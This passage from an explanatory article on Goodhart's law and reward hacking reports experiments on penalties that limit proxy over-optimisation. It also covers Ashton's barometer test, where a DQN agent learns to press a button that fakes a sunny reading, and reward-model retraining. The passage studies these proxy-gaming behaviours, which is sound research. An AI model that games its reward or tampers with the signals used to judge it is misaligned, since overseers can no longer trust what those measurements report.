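| Task | Reference policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
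| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the true reward fell below the reference policy's in every task. The χ² penalty did best in all five tasks, but its advantage was small for the language model, where each answer counts as a single action and comparing situations therefore makes no difference.

These figures come from the best penalty strength that Laidlaw and colleagues tried, which they could identify only because they knew the true reward. Their theory gives a formula for the strength, but the formula depends on r, which a developer would have to estimate by measuring the true reward on a sample. The χ² penalty also did well over a wider range of strengths, so the exact choice matters less.

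A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* pointed out another drawback of a χ² limit. It prevents the new policy from making any outcome, good or bad, vastly more likely than it was under the reference policy. The limit is therefore most useful when the reference policy is already fairly capable. If that policy almost never produces an excellent answer, the limit would discourage excellent answers along with those that exploit the proxy.

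### Does causal structure matter?

The table of good, fair and trick answers required no causal graph because choosing an answer more often changes neither its quality nor its score. The analyst needs to know only how quality and score are related among the answers the current policy gives. But besides choosing among fixed options, an agent can often change the variable that people or the agent itself use to predict the goal.

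In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning*, Ashton built a small problem to test whether learning algorithms would make this mistake. A dog in Scotland has to decide whether to wear a coat on its walk. It can see a barometer, which usually indicates whether it will be sunny. The barometer also has a button that sets the reading to high without affecting the weather. Pressing the button is the same intervention as pushing a barometer's needle by hand, except that the algorithm has to learn that this doesn't change the weather.

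The dog earns 8 points for walking in the sun without a coat and 4 for walking in the rain with one. It loses 8 if it chooses wrongly, and 1 for each period it waits or presses the button. Ashton trained two standard algorithms ten times each, without giving either access to the true air pressure.

| Algorithm | Runs in which it learned to press the button | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10 of 10 | 2.05 |
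| A2C | 0 of 10 | 4.15 |

When the barometer was low, the dog controlled by DQN pressed the button and then went out without a coat. When DQN received the true pressure as input, it never learned to press the button, and its average reward was 5.39. In a second version of the problem, where high or low pressure tended to persist, DQN again learned to press the button in all ten runs, while A2C did not learn to in any.

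Ashton's tentative explanation is that DQN learns from a store of past experiences that does not record whether a high reading followed a press of the button. DQN therefore mixes natural high readings, which usually precede sunshine, with artificial ones, which don't. A2C may keep the two apart because it learns only from the policy it is currently following. Letting the algorithm remember its previous action might solve the problem, though in realistic tasks an action can affect the evidence long afterwards.

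Some writers go further and trace every Goodhart failure to a mistake about causes. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, distinguishes mistakes about which variables affect which, about the form of those effects, and about the distribution of random influences. DQN's error is of the first kind. Assuming that longer answers are always better is a mistake about form, and treating a heavy-tailed random influence as normally distributed is a mistake about randomness.

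Mateusz counts something as a failure only if the result is disappointing and a different action would have been better, so the regressional effect is not the counterexample it seems to be. The effect occurs even if the employer understands everything about how skill and luck produce scores. But an employer who knows that a score of 4 means an average skill of 2 will not be disappointed, and has no better way to use the scores than to pick the highest.

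In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi compare the familiar case of a common cause with two other causal structures, which they call mirror confounding and a cascading structure. Each structure contains a goal, a proxy and the variables from which a model learns, and some also contain hidden variables. They conclude that a model can end up misaligned with the goal if it learns without taking the causal structure into account.

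*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues against judging a proxy by correlation. Its proposed test is whether gains in the proxy continue to be matched by gains in the goal as optimisation proceeds. Optimisation stops being useful when the matching fails. The talk compares this continued matching to the work of a Watt governor, which keeps matching the supply of steam to the demand for it.

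The hiring example supports this argument. Among the top 0.01% of applicants, the correlation is only 0.22, but each extra point on the score still brings half a point of skill. In the trick-answer example, one could not predict from the correlation of 0.82 that the matching would later fail.

When optimisation only changes how often a policy gives each answer, as in that example, the two tests agree if the correlation is remeasured as the policy changes. Gains in the proxy stop coming with gains in the goal at exactly the optimisation pressure where the correlation under the current policy reaches zero. The tests can disagree when an agent changes the causes themselves. The dog's records might show a strong overall correlation between high readings and sunshine, because most high readings occurred naturally, but pressing the button would bring no more sunshine.

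Checking for matching requires fresh measurements of the goal during optimisation. Developers can get these by collecting new human comparisons of the current policy's answers, and can then retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula for reinforcement learning that covering the same total distance, d, in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β × d × log k to the true reward. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and it cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that in later experiments by Wolf and colleagues, retraining slowed the deterioration, but each round brought a smaller gain than the one before.
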